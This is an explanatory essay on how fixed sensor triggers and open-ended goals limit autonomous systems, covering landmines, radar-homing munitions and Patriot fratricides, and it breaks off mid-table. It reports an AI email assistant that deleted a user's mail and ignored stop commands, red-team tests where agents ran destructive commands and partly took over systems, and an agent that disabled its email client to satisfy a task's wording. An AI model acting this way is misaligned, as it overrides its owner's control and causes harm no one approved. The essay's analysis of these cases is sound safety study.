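# Narrow sensor triggers and open-ended goals as ways to limit autonomous systems

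## What triggers and goals are, and how each can fail

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task on its own once a person has switched it on. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) uses roughly this definition, which covers toasters and thermostats as well as missile defences and self-driving cars. Any such system needs a rule for when to act. Sometimes a designer fixes a physical reading in advance, and the system acts whenever its sensor produces that reading. In other cases, a user states a goal in ordinary words and the system works out for itself what the goal covers.

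A pressure-activated landmine is one of the simplest examples of a trigger set to a fixed sensor reading. In a common anti-personnel design, a load of more than 10 kg compresses a spring and the mine explodes, whatever applies the load.

An AI assistant's owner might type "handle my inbox". OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to a person's email, calendar and files, is one such assistant, and the first promise on its website is that it "Clears your inbox". Clearing could mean filing newsletters, answering colleagues or deleting everything older than a week. In February 2026, OpenClaw deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that she had tried it on a small test inbox before using it on her full one, with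 the instruction to confirm before acting. According to her explanation in the AI Incident Database's entry for *Incident 1542* (2026), the program had compressed its record of the conversation and lost the instruction to seek approval. It kept running despite her commands to stop, and she had to shut it down at the computer that hosted it. Unlike the mine, which is limited by the stiffness of a spring, the assistant was limited by a piece of text stored alongside everything else it had read.

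A *trigger* is the set of sensor readings or inputs that makes a system act without a further human decision. A weapon's trigger is called a *target profile*, the pattern of sensor data that its designers take to represent a target. A *semantic goal* is an objective stated in terms of what things are or mean, so the system must interpret it before acting. Triggers and semantic goals both depend on a *proxy*, a measurable feature that stands in for the thing one cares about. For the mine, load stands in for an enemy soldier. The assistant's proxies are harder to see. It must infer what the owner would have wanted from only the text of the messages and a log of its own actions.

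### A model with two circles

In an August 2019 discussion paper for Article 36, a British non-profit that works on weapons policy, Richard Moyes described sensor-driven weapons in general terms as a sensor-analysis-force process. A sensor produces data about the surroundings, and a machine compares the data with the target profile. If they match, the system applies force at that time and place without a person looking at the data first. In the pressure mine, the plate is the sensor, the spring does the analysis and the explosive supplies the force.

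An artillery crew chooses where and when to fire because they believe the target is there, so the shell needs no description of the target. Someone who lays a mine chooses what kind of object should set it off, but not when that will happen. If the weapon can move, they don't choose the place either. According to a later policy note from Article 36, this creates uncertainty about when and where force will be applied and what will actually trigger it.

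Moyes uses two overlapping circles to show what sets a weapon off. The *intended set* contains everything its users mean to attack, and the *match set* contains everything that fits its target profile. The weapon does what its users wanted where the circles overlap. Something only in the match set causes a *false trigger*, an action nobody intended, and something only in the intended set causes a *miss*. The circles might almost coincide for a profile built on the acoustic signatures of individual enemy ships, but they are far apart for an anti-personnel mine. Tightening a crude profile usually replaces some false triggers with misses, because a real target whose signal is slightly off will no longer fit.

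"The target profile is always only an approximation of intent," Moyes writes, and he adds that the gap becomes more apparent the longer a system runs and the more varied the things it encounters. The weapon cannot distinguish wanted from unwanted matches. A farmer who steps on a mine does press on it with more than 10 kg, and every part of the mechanism works as designed. One can still call this a *misclassification* (putting something in the wrong class), whether or not anyone caused the error on purpose.

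The circles can also describe other machines if "force" is replaced with another action. The match set of an inbox assistant is everything the assistant will treat as part of its job. Its owner cannot inspect that set beforehand the way one can inspect a spring, and Yue's test on a small inbox covered only a small part of it.

### Three meanings of "narrow"

People who call a system narrow may mean that it reads few features of the world, that few things match its trigger, or that it can do little once something has matched. A system can easily have one of these properties without the others, and treating them as one causes a good deal of confusion about safety.

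A pressure mine senses only one feature, but soldiers of either side, farmers, children, livestock and vehicles can all set it off. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the yearly survey by campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions, points out that nobody can deploy a mine against a specific person. According to the survey's next edition, covered by ABC News in *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), mines and unexploded ordnance killed or wounded 6,929 people in 2025, about 84% of them civilians. The total includes munitions other than mines, so it doesn't isolate the effect of pressure triggers, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a device that senses only one feature must be selective.

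Anti-vehicle mines show that the range of things that set off a trigger, the number of features it reads and what the weapon can do can vary independently. Moyes gives 150 kg as an indicative threshold for these mines. Anything that presses with more than 150 kg also exceeds the 10 kg threshold of an anti-personnel mine, so the anti-vehicle mine responds to a narrower range of things, even though it reads the same number of features. It also carries more explosive, which makes it broader in what it can do.

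That last property is a system's *authority*, meaning how much it can do, and how often, once something has triggered it. Scharre and Horowitz illustrate this by comparing a toaster and a mine, which both run on very simple mechanical switches and act without a person in the loop but pose very different risks. They treat a machine's complexity, its relation to a human controller and the task it performs as separate dimensions, and warn that people often confuse them.

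Software has the same split, since an assistant that can only draft replies and one that can delete mail may receive the same instruction. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test of OpenClaw agents that had email accounts, unrestricted access to the command line and permission to rewrite their own operating instructions. Twenty researchers tried to make the agents go wrong, and the recorded cases include destructive commands and partial takeovers of the system. With that much access, an agent that misread an instruction could change the machine itself, where a weaker tool would only have produced a silly draft.

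People can also restrict a system from outside the device by setting *operating limits*, which are the time, area and conditions in which they allow it to run. The German Wren torpedo of the Second World War steered towards the sound of a ship's propeller, a crude profile that a merchant ship could fit as well as a warship. But a submarine crew first found a ship and fired at it, and the torpedo ran straight for 400 metres before its listening gear came on. Scharre and Horowitz count such weapons as under human control because they have little time and space in which to find a different target.

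### How a proxy fails

A proxy can fail to track what it stands for even when no one is trying to defeat it. The 150 kg threshold is supposed to separate vehicles from people. In 2001 the British charity Landmine Action had sports scientists at Loughborough University measure the forces in ordinary human movement. According to Moyes's notes, they found that a skipping child can exceed 150 kg of downward force. The fuze's designers had weight in mind, but the fuze responds to force, and a moving body presses harder than a standing one, so the match set includes children at play.

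An opponent can also break the link on purpose by *spoofing*, which means making a thing match, or stop matching, a trigger or a class. Navies used both kinds of spoofing against magnetic sea mines, which respond to the change a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field. In degaussing, coils of cable in the ship carry a current that cancels the hull's field. New Zealand's Navy Museum explains that this makes the field nearby as close as possible to what it would be with no ship there. Minesweepers also imitated ships by towing long electrodes and pulsing current through the water, which set off mines when no ship was above them.

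The other side then changed the trigger. IWM's *The 'LL' Sweep for Magnetic Mines*, the Imperial War Museums' catalogue entry for a naval training film, describes how a ship that overcorrected its magnetic field in the northern hemisphere ended up with the opposite polarity. The enemy foresaw this and laid mines for that polarity too, so the sweepers had to pulse the current both ways. *Magnetic Minesweeping*, a naval training text, describes how some mines also gained a counter that advances by one at each disturbance and fires the mine only at a set number. A sweep that sets off no mines is therefore weak evidence that the water is clear. If a trigger detects only one feature, an opponent who knows that feature can easily imitate it. A semantic goal can fail in a different way, because the system takes instructions in language. In *prompt injection*, someone places text in material that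 an AI model reads, and the model follows it as if its user had written it.

The remaining kind of failure comes from the system's own optimisation. A mine does nothing to bring about a load of 10 kg. A system with a goal searches among possible actions for ones that do well by its measure of success, and the search itself can wear the measure out. Economists know the effect as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart's remark in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) takes over from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant a list of four mechanisms behind it:

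- Regressional: the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly, so selecting on the proxy also selects for the error. A basketball team that drafts on height alone gets tall players, some of whom cannot play.
- Extremal: hard optimisation leads into unusual cases where the old correlation no longer holds.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal share a cause, and pushing on the proxy does nothing for the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) supposes that long answers tend to be good ones because informative answers run long. Training a model towards length then produces longer answers that are no better.
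- Adversarial: someone manipulates the proxy.

The adversary on that list can be an outsider, as in the summary in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), or the trained model, as in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The list therefore does not correspond neatly to accident, deception and optimisation. The regressional mechanism in particular needs very little optimisation pressure and overlaps with accident.

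A system may optimise a measure M = G + e, where G is the true goal and e the error, by picking the option with the highest M out of a great many. That option probably has a high G if large errors are very rare, but it probably just has a huge error if the errors have a long tail, meaning that huge ones turn up now and then. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on this tail. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) reviews such results and states the condition as a comparison between the thickness of the error's tail and that of the goal's. A rough measure may therefore work well enough for a system that chooses among a few familiar options, but fail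 badly for one that searches widely.

Researchers use the term *specification gaming* when a system scores well on the stated measure of a goal without achieving what the measure was meant to track. *Agents of Chaos* describes a case that comes close. An agent was trying to keep a secret it had received by email and had no tool for deleting messages, so it disabled its whole email client. It could then no longer open the message, though there was no confirmation that the message had been deleted. It is debatable whether this was optimisation or incompetence, but the agent's action fitted the wording of the task and had a side effect its owner would not have chosen.

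### The same sensor in different traffic

How often a system acts correctly depends on its sensor and on how common real targets are among the objects it encounters. Suppose 10,000 objects pass a weapon and 10 of them are real targets. Its sensor triggers on 95% of targets and 1% of other objects. On average, the weapon fires on 9.5 targets and 99.9 other objects, so about 9% of the objects it fires on are real targets.

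If other traffic is kept out so that only 100 objects pass, including the same 10 targets, the weapon still fires on an average of 9.5 targets but on only 0.9 other objects. About 91% of its actions are then right, even though the sensor hasn't changed. In general, if a share p of passing objects are targets, and the weapon fires on a fraction s of targets and f of other objects, the share of right actions is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

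| Change | Right actions | False triggers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% |
| Sensor catches every target | 10 | 99.9 | 9% |
| Sensor fires on 0.1% of other objects | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| Only 100 objects pass | 9.5 | 0.9 | 91% |

Making the sensor detect every target would bring almost no improvement. Improving the sensor alone would match the effect of clearing the traffic only if an engineer cut its false-trigger rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 11,000. According to a 2003 Russian working paper quoted by Moyes, modern fuzes classify their object with a probability above 0.95. Without a separate false-trigger rate and some idea of who else will pass, a reader can infer very little from that figure about how often such a mine will hit the right target.

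The amount of harm then depends on the weapon's authority. In the busy setting, a weapon with one shot will most likely waste it on a false trigger and be unable to fire again, while one that can fire without limit will fire on all hundred or so false triggers.

Moyes makes the same point without the arithmetic. If a weapon homes in on the heat of vehicle engines in general, its chance of hitting a military vehicle may depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are nearby. He notes that a minefield can be fenced and guarded to keep civilians out, but the mines keep working after the fence decays or the guards flee. Civilian traffic can also change for good reasons. ABC News reports that casualties in Syria rose by more than half in 2025, to 1,602, after the Assad government fell and large numbers of civilians went home. One of the landmine survey's co-authors attributed the rise to their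 return.

The example assumes that the 90 other objects that still get through resemble a target no more than the ones kept out. If the fence stops pedestrians but lets trucks through, and the weapon's targets are also trucks, the improvement will be smaller than in the example.

### Why people disagree about which is safer

Simple fixed triggers are attractive because they are predictable. Scharre and Horowitz call mines "extremely simple devices, and therefore predictable", and add that a mine has very little freedom of action because it stays in place, and the people who laid it generally know where it is. An engineer can test a threshold and tell a commander what will cross it. Article 36 fears that target profiles produced by machine learning would lose this predictability, because nobody may be able to say which features set the weapon off, and the things that wrongly match may not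 resemble a target to a human observer. A fixed trigger also does no searching, so failures that come from optimisation hardly arise. However, only the mechanism is predictable, since whoever lays a mine knows that 10 kg will set it off but not who will trigger it.

Others expect systems that take in more of the situation to be safer, since most false triggers happen because the device cannot tell one thing from another. Scharre and Horowitz point to guided weapons, which let an air force strike one building, or one floor of it, whereas bombers once destroyed whole cities. The sensors that guide these weapons have also become better at telling decoys from real targets. Some governments extend the argument to target profiles and expect more advanced processing to reduce civilian harm. A recurring suggestion in the international talks is a weapon that switches itself off when it detects an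 ambulance. The argument is even stronger for software that handles an inbox, because no fixed list of senders and keywords would do what the owner wants.

In the podcast discussion *Target profiles and labels*, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) reply that precision alone does not spare civilians, because a 2,000-pound bomb that lands exactly where its users want it still destroys the building and harms the people around it. Moyes objects that the ambulance detector adds a second profile with errors of its own, since many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances and their markings are not always visible. He also expects commanders who trust such a detector to attack in places they would otherwise have left alone. This is a plausible guess. The historical evidence for precision is also limited, because it comes mostly from weapons that pursued a target a person had already picked. It supports better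 recognition when a person chooses the target, but is much weaker evidence about machines that make the choice themselves.

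## Munitions that home on radar emissions

An anti-radar weapon steers towards the radio pulses that a radar sends out. Air forces wanted such weapons because radars guide the surface-to-air missiles that shoot down their aircraft. The United States lost more than 200 aircraft to those missiles in Vietnam alone, according to Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*. A radar pulse looks like a far more selective trigger than the 10 kg of weight that sets off a landmine, because far fewer things send out strong, regular microwave pulses than can press on a plate.

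The American HARM (high-speed anti-radiation missile) and the Israeli Harpy, a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead, both home on radar emissions. They respond to much the same signals, but a HARM flies for minutes and a Harpy for hours.

### From pulse to dive

A radar sends out short bursts of radio waves and times their echoes. The weapon transmits nothing and detects these bursts with several small antennas. A pulse that arrives from one side reaches the antennas at slightly different moments. For two antennas a distance d apart, and a signal of wavelength λ arriving at an angle θ from the weapon's nose, the difference in phase is 360° × (d/λ) × sin θ. If the antennas are 5 cm apart and the wavelength is 10 cm, a radar 10° to one side produces a difference of about 31°. The weapon turns until the difference is zero, which points it at the radar. This method gives direction but not distance,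 so a simple seeker has no position to steer toward if the signal stops.

If the weapon used only the direction of a signal, it could home on any transmitter. Its computer therefore sorts incoming pulses into groups that seem to share a source, and compares each group with an emitter library, a stored list of known radars and the pulses they produce. Frequency rules out many other transmitters, such as car parking radars, which work at much higher frequencies than most air-defence radars. But ships, airports and weather stations use some of the same bands as armies, so the library must also list the length of the pulses and the spacing between them.

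The spacing and length of a radar's pulses depend on its purpose, so they help indicate what the radar is for. A radar normally waits for the echo of one pulse before sending the next, since otherwise it may match an echo to the wrong pulse. With a gap T between pulses, it can measure distances up to cT/2 without this confusion, where c is the speed of light. A gap of 1 millisecond allows 150 km, which suits a radar that searches the sky, while a gap of 0.2 milliseconds allows only 30 km. In a simple radar, a pulse of length τ cannot distinguish objects less than cτ/2 apart, which is 150 m for a one-microsecond pulse. A radar that guides a missile onto an aircraft needs finer measurements than one that only gives warning.

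The weapon's library of radar signatures is its target profile. Each entry has to cover a range of values because many radars are designed to vary their frequency and pulse spacing. A hypothetical entry might accept frequencies of 5.2 to 5.4 GHz, pulses of 0.9 to 1.1 microseconds, and gaps between pulses of 0.4 to 0.6 milliseconds. As in any target profile, wider ranges reduce misses but increase false triggers. Governments keep the real entries secret, so outsiders cannot check which friendly or civilian radars match them.

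If several radars match, the weapon selects one using a preset order of priority. It then steers down the signal and explodes at or near the antenna. IAI's manufacturer brochure, *HARPY* (2025), advertises a vertical dive that maximizes the warhead's effect and "wide RF coverage", meaning the receiver can pick up many frequencies. Buyers will see this coverage as protection against misses, but it also means that the number of radars that match depends heavily on what the operator loads.

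### Minutes and hours

In an interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the introduction to autonomous weapons discussed earlier and later oversaw the Pentagon's policy on them, describes how pilots normally use a HARM. A pilot believes that a particular enemy radar is a legitimate target and fires. After some distance the missile switches on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it, and nobody supervises or controls it after launch.

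An operator can send a Harpy to an area without knowing of any radar there, and it circles until a matching radar switches on. Brookings, drawing on Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, reports that a HARM can fly for about 4.5 minutes with a range of 55 miles, while a Harpy can fly for 2.5 hours with a range of more than 300 miles. Gettinger and Holland Michel's *Loitering Munitions* lists a newer version that can stay up for nine hours. Brookings compares such weapons to airborne mines, although they eventually run out of fuel.

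An example with invented numbers shows how much flight time matters. Suppose an unwanted radar that matches the library comes on within reach at random, once every ten hours on average. The chance that this happens at least once during a flight of t hours is 1 − e^(−t/10). With the same library in each case, that chance is 0.7% for a HARM's 4.5 minutes, 22% for 2.5 hours and 59% for nine hours. A real Harpy may hit a proper target first, which would lower its figures, but it also covers more ground, which would raise them.

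In practice, the distinction between the HARM and the Harpy is less clear. Over Kosovo in 1999, NATO crews fired well over half of their HARMs pre-emptively, before any radar had come on, in case one did while their aircraft were nearby. A HARM fired this way works like a Harpy with a very short flight time. The crew chooses a place and a window of a few minutes, and the missile has a target only if the enemy turns on a radar there during that window.

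### The case for a radar trigger

CEPA, a think tank in Washington, makes a good case for the Harpy. The Harpy engages only radars within an area and frequency range that a human operator chose beforehand, and it cannot learn or rewrite its own rules. Its behaviour therefore remains predictable even though every stage of the attack is automatic. Engineers can feed recorded pulses into the receiver on a bench and see which ones it accepts.

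The choice of target also helps limit these weapons. Most radars that emit missile-guidance pulses belong to armed forces, and such a radar threatens aircraft when it is working. The weapon does not target people as such, and a farmer walking past does not set it off. Bode and Watts, who are critics of these weapons, recommend in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023) that sensor-based weapons be restricted to objects that are military by nature. An air-defence radar fits that description about as well as anything does.

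Another advantage, and I think the most important one for the trigger itself, is that a radar cannot easily hide from it and keep working. A radar that stops transmitting escapes the weapon but can no longer track aircraft, whereas a ship can cancel its magnetic field and still sail and fight. The proxy here is the activity that makes the target dangerous, and few triggers are as hard to evade without losing capability.

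CEPA concedes that a risk of collateral damage remains. Bode and Watts worry more about how long and how far the weapon can fly, which makes people less sure when and where it will strike, and they want limits on both. They also point out that it is unclear whether any force has ever used the Harpy in its autonomous mode, though many people cite it as an existing autonomous weapon. The safety record of this kind of trigger therefore comes mostly from the HARM, which flies for far less time.

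### Whose radar it is

A radar pulse carries information about the radar that emitted it, but not about who owns the radar or what surrounds it. Horowitz remarks that the missile would still fly to the radar even if the radar were on top of a school or a hospital. He still prefers these weapons to area bombing, as he did in his work with Scharre, although they can hit the wrong radar.

This happened several times in the Gulf War of 1991. The Pentagon's list of friendly-fire incidents, printed in Stars and Stripes (1991), includes four involving HARMs. On 2 February, an Air Force F-4G fired one that failed to acquire its original target and locked onto an American unit's radar instead, wounding two soldiers. On 23 February, a HARM from an unknown aircraft struck a Marine radar unit, killing one Marine and wounding another. Two more came down, or probably did, near the American frigates *Nicholas*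 and *Jarrett*, injuring no one.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Friendly Fire* (1991) reports that at least four missiles had evidently "flexed", or changed the frequency they were homing on, during the flight to Iraqi targets. They then picked up secondary targets that happened to be American. The crews' knowledge of the first radar was useless after the change, because the sensor trigger alone determined the new target.

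American forces fired more than 1,000 HARMs in that war, so the known friendly-fire cases come to less than 0.4% of shots. This is a low rate for a weapon that nobody can call back. However, it counts only accidents that affected the Americans' own side, so it would exclude a missile that lost track of an Iraqi radar and landed among Iraqis.

The best-known case came twelve years later, during the invasion of Iraq. On 24 March 2003, about 30 miles south of Najaf, the radar of an American Patriot air-defence battery locked onto an American F-16. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reports Central Command's account that the jet then fired a HARM, which damaged the radar. No one was hurt. Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) quotes a defence official who explained that the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery.

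*Preventing "Fratricide"* (MIT Technology Review, 2005) says the attackers mistook the Patriot radar for an enemy missile system. Pilots had reason to be nervous, since a Patriot had shot down a British Tornado the day before. Trench Art, a website on military affairs, reports that the Air Force says the pilot did not know whose radar it was. It also quotes another F-16 pilot who was not sorry and said, "from our perspective they're now down one radar". That remark shows how the pilots felt about Patriots, but it is not evidence that the pilot who fired knew the radar was friendly.

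If the Air Force's account is correct, having a person in the loop made no difference because the pilot and the missile both relied on the radar's emissions, which matched those of a threat. A human check catches a machine's mistake only if the person has information the machine lacks, such as the locations of friendly batteries.

The mix of radars transmitting may have made matters worse. Trench Art counts 62 Patriot firing units behind the advancing troops, while Iraq offered only token resistance to the air campaign. In a made-up example, 40 enemy and 60 friendly radars are transmitting, and a weapon's library accepts 95% of the enemy radars and 2% of the friendly ones. About 97% of the matches are then enemy radars. If the enemy shuts down all but two of its radars, that share drops to 61%, with no change to the weapon. In general, when an enemy turns off its radars, friendly radars make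 up a larger share of those the weapon could hit.

### Switching off

On 28 April 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, a Yugoslav ground radar locked onto a NATO jet near the Bulgarian border. The jet fired a HARM in self-defence, but the missile flew into Bulgaria and wrecked a house in a suburb of Sofia, injuring nobody. CBS News' *Stray Missile Hits Sofia* reports NATO's explanation that the missile strayed after the radar shut down.

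*NATO Plane Mistakenly Hits Bulgarian Suburb* (Los Angeles Times) quotes analysts who speculated that the Yugoslavs had deliberately provoked the shot close to the border and then cut the signal. There is no proof of this, but it would have been a clever use of the trigger, because the defender could have sent an enemy missile into a neutral country just by switching a radar on and then off. In June a British minister told Parliament that six missiles had fallen on Bulgaria during the conflict and that NATO accepted five as its own (Hansard, 1999). She did not give the types, so the Sofia missile is the only one of the six that was clearly a radar-homing weapon.

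Yugoslav crews usually aimed simply to survive, so they would transmit for 20 seconds and shut down again. At the average speed implied by Brookings' figures, a HARM covers between 6 and 7 km in that time, so a missile fired from much further away would lose the radar's signal long before it arrived.

Air Force Materiel Command puts the number of HARMs fired in the campaign at 743. There is no reliable count of the radars they destroyed. What exists is a Pentagon tally of missile units destroyed by weapons of every kind, which Air & Space Forces Magazine printed with a warning that definitive numbers were not yet available:

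| Yugoslav system | Units destroyed, by any weapon | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| SA-2 | 2 battalions | 67% |
| SA-3 | 10 battalions | 70% |
| SA-6 | 3 batteries | 10% |

HARMs did not cause all of these losses, but even if they had, NATO would have fired about 50 for each unit destroyed. The mobile SA-6 survived best. NATO crews fired 389 HARMs at SA-6 radars, but all of NATO's weapons together destroyed only three SA-6 batteries. According to Air Force Materiel Command, the Serbs launched as many surface-to-air missiles on the last day of the campaign as on the first.

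The HARM did badly by the number of radars destroyed, but that number is only a proxy for its aim, which was to protect aircraft. Fear of the HARM kept the tracking radars off most of the time, and Yugoslav crews fired many of their missiles without radar guidance. They launched more than 800 missiles in 78 days and brought down two aircraft. Jamming, towed decoys and evasive flying also helped keep losses low. Still, while a radar is off, the attacker gets much of the benefit of having destroyed it. To maintain the threat, NATO had to keep sending aircraft until the end of the war.

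The Harpy's long flight helps counter the 20-second trick. A crew can easily wait out a missile that will be gone in under five minutes, but the Harpy circles for hours, so the crew would have to give up radar cover for that long, and for as long again if the enemy sends another. The same endurance also gives the weapon more time to encounter the wrong radar.

### India and Pakistan in May 2025

Militaries have used radar-seeking weapons often since 2020. Brookings says Azerbaijan's loitering munitions were particularly successful against Armenia's older air defences in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, and Ukraine has fired HARMs at Russian radars. Loitering versions had their fullest recent test in the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025.

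On the morning of 8 May, India attacked Pakistani air-defence radars, reportedly with a mix of Harpys and Harops. The Harop is a newer relative of the Harpy whose camera lets an operator choose the target. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* finds overwhelming evidence of the attack in videos and debris. India said it had "neutralized" a radar in Lahore. Pakistan said it had shot down 25 drones, but admitted that one attack had injured four soldiers and partly damaged some equipment. After a second wave that night, India said it had hit another radar, and Pakistan said it had shot down another 48 drones.

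Outside assessments disagree about the results. A Swiss study, summarised in The Wire's *Pakistan Had Tactical Victory on First Night of Op Sindoor*, concludes that India knocked out at least two early-warning radars, at Chunian and Pasrur. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Drones, Long-Range Anti-radiation Missiles, and the Next Indo-Pakistan Crisis*, by a graduate of Pakistan's National Defence University, counters that no commercial satellite imagery confirms those hits, and calls the number of systems neutralised almost negligible compared with the number of drones launched. The claim of damage at Lahore is the best supported, since Pakistan's own admission partly backs it. These accounts do not separate Harpys from Harops, so it is impossible to tell from them how many targets were selected using a stored radar profile and how many by an operator.

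Both sides apparently tried to manipulate the trigger. Ahmad (2026), writing for an air-power centre in Islamabad, says that Pakistan held its fire to keep its radars hidden, put out decoy radars, waited for the drones to run low and then shot them down with guns below 3,000 feet. A decoy emitter copies a radar's pulses and can be much cheaper than the radar. A weapon that detects only pulses cannot tell a good copy from the original. Quwa's *2025 Indian-Pakistani Conflict* (2025) relays a claim from a purported Pakistani military source that the air-defence radars were off. These accounts are consistent, but they come from the Pakistani side and nobody has verified them.

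India seems to have tried to get Pakistani operators to switch on their radars. Searchers in Pakistan found the remains of Banshees, which are target drones for gunnery practice, and the Royal Australian Air Force's *The Four-Day Near-Peer Air War* judges that India probably used them as decoys. An operator who sees what looks like an incoming aircraft has a strong reason to switch on the radar, and doing so sets off a Harpy. Quwa's source adds that some of the Harops carried equipment to record Pakistani radar signals and send them back. If so, India may also have been collecting signals for its next emitter library.

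### What newer seekers add

Designers have mostly responded by giving the weapon other ways to find its target besides the radar pulse. The AGM-88E, an American successor to the original HARM, has satellite navigation and a small radar, so it can continue towards a transmitter that has stopped transmitting. India's Rudram-II adds an infrared imaging seeker, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs. Such a seeker might reject a bare decoy transmitter on a pole, but a defender can build a decoy with the right shape and heat.

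These additions help prevent misses caused by radar shutdown or cheap decoys, but they do much less to prevent false triggers. A missile that stores the location of a signal's source will store a friendly radar's location equally well, and an infrared image of a radar truck does not establish who owns it. If the F-16 near Najaf had carried a missile with a better memory, the Patriot crew could not have saved their radar even by switching it off in time.

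A missile with satellite navigation can be programmed not to strike outside a permitted zone. That restriction could have spared the house in Sofia. It would protect a friendly battery only if whoever drew the zone knew where the battery was that day, and in March 2003 the Patriots were moving forward behind the troops. The missiles' range is also growing. The Australian Institute of International Affairs puts the range of the latest AGM-88 at more than 200 km, over twice Brookings' figure for the HARM, so each shot will pass over more ground where another radar can come on.

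## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American Patriot air-defence system has a target profile for missiles that home in on radar, because these threaten any battery that has to keep its own radar on. In March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet matched that profile as it came in to land, and a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot it down. Ten days later, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 after a false alarm about a ballistic missile. Three airmen died in the two shootdowns, even though a Patriot measures many more features of its target than a mine does and has a crew who can overrule it.

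A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An engineer once told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a short-lived American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few other objects fly that high, but a Patriot watches lower and busier air, where mistakes are much more likely. The Army at first told units not to use automatic mode, but this changed in the Gulf War of 1991 because Iraq's ballistic missiles left operators too little time to control each step themselves. According to Hawley, the Army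 came out of that war trusting the mode far too much.

### A landing aircraft that matched a missile

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. ZG710 was the second of two Tornados returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the jet appeared on their screen as an anti-radiation missile, such as the HARM, heading straight for them. The battery sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew fired, and the missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet, just after it had begun its descent, killing both men on board. The inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence.

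The Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to the query. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on the many types available worldwide. The ministry does not list these types, but such weapons include both the fast HARM and the slow Harpy.

A profile that combines many weapons can also match objects that resemble none of them. Suppose one missile flies at 600 to 900 metres per second and dives at 5° to 15°, and another flies at 150 to 300 metres per second and dives at 30° to 60°. If a programmer stores only the lowest and highest value of each feature, the combined profile accepts anything that flies at 150 to 900 metres per second and descends at 5° to 60°. An aircraft descending at 200 metres per second and 6° fits this profile, though it is too slow for the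 first missile and its descent is too shallow for the second. The Patriot's actual rules are secret and certainly more complicated, but any list of ranges has this weakness.

Geography was also a problem, because enemy missiles and friendly aircraft returning home both head for bases and the batteries near them.

The electronic query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), should have resolved the confusion. A ground station sends a signal, and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. Despite its name, IFF can only identify friends. The right code is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence may come from an enemy, a friend with a broken transponder, or a friend using a code that the station cannot check. The Patriot's designers counted silence as one of the marks of a missile, using it as a proxy for "not one of ours", and this proxy failed on 23 March.

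### The failures that coincided

The ground crew had tested the Tornado's encrypted reply, called Mode 4, before the engines started, and it worked. The inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query after that. It concluded that the transponder had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, and that some failures of this kind might not show up in the cockpit. The Royal Air Force had procedures for returning without a working transponder, but a crew could use them only if they knew about the fault.

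Coalition aircraft also had an unencrypted reply, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications suite was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought this might have made the codes harder to get. Without the suite, the crew also lacked a wider picture of the air traffic, which would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly. The procedures for returning aircraft also did not take the positions of the Patriot batteries into account.

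The missing codes may matter less than their place on this list suggests. If a power failure disabled the whole transponder, the Tornado would not have replied in Mode 1 either. The missing communications equipment looks more serious because it weakened more than one safeguard. To take invented numbers, if three independent safeguards each fail one time in 100, all three fail together one time in a million. If two of them depend on the same equipment, and that equipment is missing one time in 100, all three fail together one time in 10,000. For a battery already without the equipment, the figure is one in 100. A coincidence of failures can therefore be much more likely than it looks afterwards.

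The crew then had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the inquiry. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may start from different moments, but neither work explains the difference. A HARM covers about 20 km in a minute, and a crew that waits too long may lose its radar or be killed. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training concentrated on generic threats and did not teach them to spot false alarms. Yet waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, since the inquiry believed that the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed.

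### Eleven engagements

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The overall error rate of 18% is bad, and the rate differed greatly between the two profiles involved.

| Profile that led to the shot | Engagements | Real missiles | Friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | 10 | 9 | 1 |
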